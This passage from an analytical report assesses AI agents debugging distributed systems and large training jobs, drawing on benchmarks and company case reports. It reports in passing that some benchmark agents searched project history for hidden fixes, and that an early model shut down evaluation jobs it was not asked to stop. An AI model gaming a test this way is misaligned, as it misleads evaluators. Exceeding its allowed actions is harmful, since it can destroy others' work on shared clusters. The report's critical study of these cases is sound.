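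Some of the other new problems are metastable failures, in which a brief disturbance pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the disturbance ends. In one of them, a hotel-booking service waits only 50 milliseconds for an answer and then retries up to 30 times. A short period of heavy processor load delays the answers, the retries add more load, and the answers stay slow. To explain the failure, an agent has to connect the retry setting with the shortage of processing capacity. Agents usually found the retry setting, but none identified both causes in any of these problems. A slow rank in a training job is simpler in one respect, because the ranks waiting for it don't add to its work.

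SREGym's results are older than DistDebug-Bench's, and the models it tested are at least one generation behind. Better models may have closed part of the gap on the new problems since May.

### Bugs in training and serving software

Benchmarks built from bugs in the software that trains and serves models would be more relevant to machine-learning infrastructure, and such bugs have already been collected. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) examines 308 resolved bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, which developers use to split large models across GPUs. Only nine of them come from Megatron-LM, so a benchmark based on this collection would provide little evidence about that framework. DistDebug-Bench includes 21 bugs from Ray, which is widely used to spread machine-learning work over several machines. GPT-5.4's block coverage was 56.7%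 on the Ray bugs and 66.6% on all 120 bugs, but the Ray sample is so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Two benchmarks use software that serves models to users. *ISO-Bench* (2026) has 54 optimisation tasks from two open-source serving systems, vLLM and SGLang, and checks both whether the agent picked the right bottleneck and whether the code got faster. Picking the bottleneck is a kind of diagnosis, but of slow code rather than broken code. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026), a September benchmark from NVIDIA, has 53 tasks based on recent changes to SGLang, most of which involve adding features. The best models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 75% of them.

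SWE-Serve helps distinguish code that looks right from code that works in a complete system. For 19 tasks, the hidden tests start a real server and send it requests. The models' patches passed all the tests in 45.9% of attempts. When Williams and colleagues ignored the live-server tests, the pass rate rose to 69.4%, so about a third of the patches that passed the other tests failed on a live server. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because removing any tests makes passing easier. In a matched comparison, removing live-server tests allowed about twice as many additional patches to pass as removing the same number of other tests, but the difference in pass rates was small and could have been due to chance.

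Among the SWE-Serve tasks that needed a GPU, the pass rate was 29 percentage points lower for the six whose tests involved concurrent operations than for the rest. This is consistent with the results across DDBench's tiers, but neither benchmark used a cluster. SWE-Serve runs on CPUs or a single H100 GPU and excludes tasks that need several GPUs or machines. Six tasks is also a small sample, and those tasks may be harder for other reasons.

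### From databases to accelerator clusters

DDBench and DistDebug-Bench are better evidence about coordination bugs in general than about failed training jobs. The databases, consensus libraries and messaging systems in these benchmarks have to handle servers that disagree or become unreachable, while a training job mostly needs all its ranks to perform the same operations in the same order. That makes some training faults easier to find, because a tool can compare ranks that should be doing the same thing. But the benchmarks leave out defective GPUs, failing network cards and faults that occur only with tens of thousands of ranks. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that running each case in one container excludes behaviour that emerges only at production scale. They also cite an earlier study in which a few machines were enough to reproduce most of the production failures it examined.

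The selection of bugs probably favours the agents. Every bug in the benchmark has a known fix, and Jiang and colleagues excluded bugs whose cause they couldn't mark precisely. Of 4,789 ZooKeeper issues, 18 ended up in the benchmark. Clusters also produce faults that nobody ever explains, and a benchmark that needs a correct answer for each bug can't include them.

Because the bugs are public, their solutions may be in the models' training data, and agents can also look them up. In early runs of DistDebug-Bench, 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts contained the original issue number, which should have been hidden, and some agents had searched the project's later history for the fix. After Jiang and colleagues deleted that history, the number fell to four, and they discarded and repeated the affected attempts. In both benchmarks, older bugs were no easier than recent ones, which suggests that memorizing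 the fixes contributed little. Yan and colleagues compared 155 successful patches with the developers' fixes and found the actual fix in five. However, models still have general knowledge of these projects from training, which they would lack for a laboratory's private code.

The tests may also understate what the best agents can do in other ways. Jiang and colleagues ran most models, including Astra and Opus 5.5, at medium reasoning effort and in a very simple harness. The harness may matter less than expected. GPT-5.2-Codex reached a block coverage of 59.5% in the simple harness but only 49.9% in OpenAI's own Codex, where it named less code. In SWE-Serve, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also did no better in their makers' harnesses. Opus 5's score there rose only from 74% at high effort to 75% at maximum, but a step up from medium effort might help more with difficult diagnoses. None of these harnesses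 includes the tools that companies have built for comparing ranks, which would be a larger advantage on a real cluster.

Neither benchmark tests the effect of slow feedback. DistDebug-Bench instructs agents to avoid long tests and networked services, so they mostly judge from reading the code. In DDBench, agents can run whatever they like, but every bug has the same 30-minute limit. A direct test would give two groups of agents the same bugs and the same number of trials, but return each result within seconds to one group and after 40 minutes to the other. If both groups did equally well, slow feedback would hurt agents mainly by reducing the number of trials they can run.

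## Case reports of agents debugging large training jobs

The benchmarks don't involve accelerators, so evidence about agents on real training jobs comes mainly from the companies that run them. Some of their accounts are much more detailed than others. Meta engineers published the most thorough one about hangs in June 2026, but it describes a method and illustrates it with a typical case, not a real incident.

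### Why the timeout points to the wrong place

In a PyTorch job, the CPU queues calculations and collective operations without waiting for earlier ones to finish, and the GPU works through them in order. PyTorch puts a marker in the queue before and after each collective operation. The watchdog is a separate CPU thread that regularly checks whether the GPU has passed the second marker within the time limit, which is ten minutes by default.

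A rank that skips the operation never queues the markers its watchdog times, so the clock runs only on the ranks that joined, which are usually the healthy ones. The error message contains the operation's number, type and size, and a stack trace. But the trace comes from the watchdog's own thread and doesn't show the training code that called the operation. The error's usual name, NCCL watchdog timeout, is misleading because the watchdog is part of PyTorch, not NVIDIA's NCCL.

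The same problem exists on Google's TPUs. According to *Troubleshooting*, a guide for the open-source training program MaxText, the component that communicates across the data centre is usually the first to report a hang, but the fault is most often elsewhere.

Waiting longer rarely helps, because almost all of these timeouts at Meta occur when ranks get out of step, not when communication is slow. More than 60% start on the CPU side, for example when one rank is stuck loading data or takes a different branch in the code. Another 20–30% come from network or hardware problems, which can also put ranks out of step.

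ByteDance, by contrast, traced most of its hangs to infrastructure. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the two companies classify causes differently and three of the four training systems in Meta's figures are for recommendation models. If an agent's main advantage is reading unfamiliar code quickly, it is more useful for Meta's mix of faults than for ByteDance's.

### From the timeout to the code

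In Liu and colleagues' method, the agent first groups the ranks by how far they got. It can compare them because PyTorch numbers the collective operations in each process group. In their example, a job fails with a timeout in an all-reduce. Most ranks are waiting in operation 812, a handful have reached only 811, and one has stopped scheduling collective operations. That rank's CPU is in a different part of the training step.

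The odd rank has probably either stalled or taken a different path through the code, and the two problems need different fixes. To find out which it is, the agent works backwards through the records to the earliest point where the ranks disagree. In the example, the ranks' records match through a certain training step, but in the next step the odd rank never reaches the point where the ranks combine their gradients.

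The agent then reads the code that runs a training step and finds that it can return early, perhaps after catching an exception or because of something in that rank's batch of data. Because the condition depends on local data, one rank can return while the others continue the step. The fix is to have the ranks decide jointly, so that all of them stop if any one needs to.

The agent suggests a small probe to confirm this explanation before anyone relies on it, such as a log entry just before each collective operation or a check that all ranks have made the same decision. With a ten-minute timeout, each hang on 1,000 accelerators wastes about 167 accelerator-hours, whereas a check at the branch stops the job almost immediately.

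Such probes make an intermittent timeout fail faster and make its cause clear, but they don't make it happen more often, so Liu and colleagues are only partly right that the probes turn it into a fast, deterministic failure. If one batch in a million triggers the early return, engineers still have to wait for that batch. The check also has to come before the branch, because ranks must communicate to compare decisions, and a rank that had already returned would not take part.

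The example accounts for the rank that returned early but not for the handful of ranks at operation 811. They may have been waiting for the odd rank in another process group, or there may have been a second fault, which a real investigation would have to rule out.

People can get this kind of diagnosis wrong too. In one of PyTorch's case studies, GPUs at Meta were stuck in two consecutive operations because wrongly configured input sizes had let some ranks finish the first too soon and move on. The two were variants of the same operation, and engineers began by asking why the ranks had chosen different variants. The method of looking for the earliest mismatch would have pointed engineers to the first operation.

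But the agent follows a procedure that experts had already worked out. A talk summary on @Scale, the Meta site that also carries the June account, describes a year of investigation that produced a list of the main causes and a decision tree for finding them. The agent works with what Liu and colleagues call "a little directional support", and a person checks the root cause and writes the fix. The summary mentions "strong early results" from agents but gives no figures. The June account doesn't name the model, and it doesn't report how many timeouts the agent tried to diagnose or how often it was right.

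### A crash that came back on demand

Anthropic reports that in its incident with the faulty upgrade, Claude took about two hours to isolate the debugging flag, reproduce the crash reliably and confirm a fix. It estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, that would make Claude 8 to 12 times as fast, but nobody did the work by hand for comparison.

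Feedback here was probably much faster than in most cluster debugging. Each test changed one setting, and if each had taken 40 minutes, Claude could have run only three in two hours, one after another. Unless it was very lucky, the tests took minutes or it ran several at once. The crash was also reliable, so a single clean run was enough to rule out a suspected cause, whereas an intermittent fault can take dozens.

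The tens of thousands of failing jobs also helped by giving Claude plenty of examples to examine, and engineers already knew that the trouble had started with an upgrade. Most of the jobs must have been fairly small, since 20,000 jobs running at once on 100 accelerators each would have needed two million accelerators. Anthropic doesn't report the size of the jobs or whether the crash involved communication between ranks, and a bad flag can crash a program on one accelerator just as easily.

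### Slowdowns and a false alarm on 192 GPUs

The case reports in AMD's March 2026 article are much more detailed. The company gave Claude Code and Cursor, another coding agent, written diagnostic procedures and a database of measurements from the GPUs, the network, the machines and the training program. Four of the five cases involve problems on 24 machines with a total of 192 GPUs. The fifth is a routine performance profile on 64 GPUs.

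In one case, a job was running without errors but had become 23% slower. The agent found that four of the 24 machines were resending lost network data. A person resubmitted the job without those four, and throughput rose from 2,520 to 3,287 tokens per second on each GPU. This is good evidence that the fault was among the four, but all four were removed at once, so it doesn't show that each was bad.

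Another job failed at step 71 with a message that two of its processes had crashed. The agent noticed that one of these processes had logged its own reported crash, which a crashed process can't do. It calculated that the processes would have stopped responding 15 minutes before the job ended, and checked the machines' power use over that period. Both machines had been drawing about 900 watts per GPU, the same as a healthy machine nearby. The processes had been training normally, but a design flaw in the coordination software had blocked the signals that showed they were running. As with a communication timeout, the error message was wrong about the source of the failure.

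The third fault reduced throughput by only 1%, equivalent to losing about two of the 192 GPUs. Jobs restored from a checkpoint ran slower than fresh ones with the same settings. GPU load, power and network errors were the same in both, but each machine in the restored job had about 17 extra threads competing for its CPUs. The agent traced them to communication channels that the restore code had opened and never closed.

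AMD then applied two patches, which recovered 85% of the lost speed. One closed the channels, and the other removed unnecessary compilation that also slowed the job. AMD reports only the patches' combined effect, so the extra threads may explain just part of the loss.

The remaining diagnosis is the least certain. Throughput in a mixture-of-experts job began to fall around step 450, although every hardware measurement was normal. The agent found that a term in the training objective that keeps the sub-networks evenly loaded had spiked at the same step. It concluded that the model had begun routing its inputs in a way that required more communication. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the two changes coinciding, and AMD describes no rerun to test it.

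AMD says the agent reached its conclusions in minutes, but acknowledges that several of the cases were hard to attribute at first and needed repeated analysis and correction. The reported times therefore probably leave out earlier attempts. After each incident, AMD adds what it learned to the written procedures, so the agent may do well on faults like these and still struggle with a new one.

The agent could read logs, measurements and source code, but it could not start, stop or change jobs. AMD restricted it so that a mistake could not damage running work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites an example of such a mistake from Anthropic's system card, in which an early version of the model was asked to end one evaluation job but also shut down others. On a shared cluster, that could destroy hours of other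 people's work. AMD's results suggest that an agent can do much of the diagnosis without being able to control jobs.

### Debugging its own training run

*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the model "was instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for the release, and early versions of the model helped to improve the training of later ones. The announcement mentions debugging infrastructure problems only briefly and says more about other work, such as tracking patterns during training and comparing the model's behaviour with that of earlier models.

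Engineers also used Codex to find out why the serving system had a low cache hit rate, meaning that it too often repeated work instead of reusing earlier results. During the launch, GPT-5.3-Codex adjusted the size of GPU clusters as traffic rose and fell.

This is the only account here of an agent working on a leading model's training run, but it gives the least detail about what the agent did. "Debug" could mean anything from explaining an odd training curve to finding the rank that caused a hang. OpenAI doesn't describe any faults in the run, say how many accelerators the run used, or mention any incorrect diagnoses. The February announcement and the later fall in support requests both show that researchers found agents useful, but we can't tell from either which problems the agents helped with.

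### When the diagnosis was wrong

Detailed public reports of agents failing on large training jobs are hard to find. Two failures from other kinds of systems come fairly close.

Monaco's *When AI Gets Desperate* is an engineer's account of a hang in a system that processes uploaded files. The system used no accelerators, but the hang was intermittent and several programs shared the work. Rerunning the job fixed the problem temporarily. The engineer asked an AI system several times to find the root cause, but the AI never gave a satisfying answer because it was examining the wrong process.

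The engineer was partly responsible, having steered the AI system toward the upload code. The fault seemed obviously to be there because only the upload job ever hung, while every other job that used the same shared services ran well. A better clue was that each stuck program had exactly 216 bytes waiting unread on its connection to a shared service. Random network trouble would probably leave a different amount each time, so the identical number suggests that the same thing was going wrong at the same point.

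Anthropic's Mythos 5 system card describes the other failure, which happened while Claude was monitoring a software release on a live service. Six minutes after the release, Claude reported no sign of errors, and an hour later it still saw no reason to undo the change. But it had searched for only one kind of error, while 77,000 errors of another kind had built up under different names.

Once the incident was clear, Claude estimated that it had affected 37,000 to 54,000 requests, but the true figure was around a million. Claude had counted a log entry that was never written for requests that hung until the user gave up or a one-hour limit was reached. A hung training job can also fail to log anything. Claude also blamed the incident for an alert that had fired about three and a half minutes before the change took effect. It had repeated that claim from a helper agent without comparing the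 times.

The user caught the mistake about the alert by asking whether it made sense, and Claude said this was the third time such a question had exposed a real error. Anthropic found guesses stated as fact in 41 of the card's 886 sessions, or about 5%, though those sessions covered all kinds of work.

### The cases compared

| Case | Accelerators | Reproducible? | Evidence supplied | Agent's access | Human role | Time | Outcome |
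|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's timeout workflow | Not stated | Generic example | Records from all ranks, stack traces, code | Not stated | Designed the workflow, checks cause, writes fix | Not stated | No success rate |
| Crash after upgrade | Not stated | Yes, reliably | A little text, live jobs | Cluster | Pointed Claude at the incident | About 2 hours | Flag found, fix confirmed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex's own training | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Researchers used it as a tool | Not stated | "Debugged", no details |
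| Slow network links | 192 | Persisted in one job | Logs, measurements, code | Read only | Asked a question, reran the job | Minutes | Speed restored |
| False crash report | 192 | Recurred at random steps | Same | Read only | Asked for triage | Minutes | Processes shown to be alive |
| Slow restored jobs | 192 | Yes | Same | Read only | Asked a question | Minutes | 85% of lost speed recovered |
| Slowdown from routing | 192 | Not retested | Same | Read only | Asked a question | Minutes | Plausible, untested |
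| Hung upload job | None | Intermittent | Not stated | Not stated | Steered the search wrongly | Several attempts | Wrong process examined |
| Faulty release | Not stated | Live incident | Error counts, traces | Live service data | Challenged the claims | Over an hour before recognition | Called healthy, errors undercounted 20-fold |

In the successful cases with enough detail to judge, the agent had records from the running system and something healthy to compare them with. The AMD agent compared slow machines with fast ones, restored jobs with fresh ones, and suspect processes with a neighbouring process. Meta's method compares outlier ranks with the majority. This fits the benchmark finding that agents repair more distributed bugs when someone gives them the right evidence. But comparisons can also mislead. In the upload job, comparison with healthy jobs made everything they shared with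 the broken one seem less likely to be at fault.

Quick feedback was also common, even on 192 GPUs. A slowdown is visible at every training step, and a step in one of AMD's jobs took about 30 seconds. If steps in its other jobs took about as long, a rerun could show within minutes whether a change had worked. The false crash report needed no rerun, because the database had already recorded what the processes were doing. None of the detailed successes involved a rare hang that took hours to recur and left few records, the kind of problem for which slow feedback should matter most.

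Agents can show poor judgement even when feedback is fast. Anthropic reports that when outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, it found four of the five key insights and successfully debugged failures along the way. The testers also found that it tested its hypotheses too little and was too confident in its conclusions. They warned that the task might suit AI unusually well, because it had fairly fast feedback and depended little on outside infrastructure. But Mythos Preview was short of time, so the result probably understates what it can do.

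### What the reports can establish

One well-documented success is enough to refute the claim that agents can't debug training jobs on many accelerators. AMD's cases refute it for slowdowns and a misleading crash report on 192 GPUs. No published case refutes it for hangs on 10,000 GPUs.

The reports also cannot show how often agents succeed. A company that publishes five successes may have tried five cases or fifty, so its success rate could be 100% or 10%. AMD has a commercial interest too, since it sells the accelerators and promotes the monitoring software that the agent used. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, it has more reason to publish its best cases than to describe a wrong diagnosis that wasted a week of cluster time. Published failures are also a selective sample, because engineers are more likely to write about strange bugs than ordinary ones.

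Meta could probably provide a success rate more easily than the others. When a job times out, it saves a set of records covering every rank, and nearly all of these sets are complete. Engineers could run the agent on every timeout over a few months, write down each diagnosis before anyone fixed the fault, and count how many were correct.
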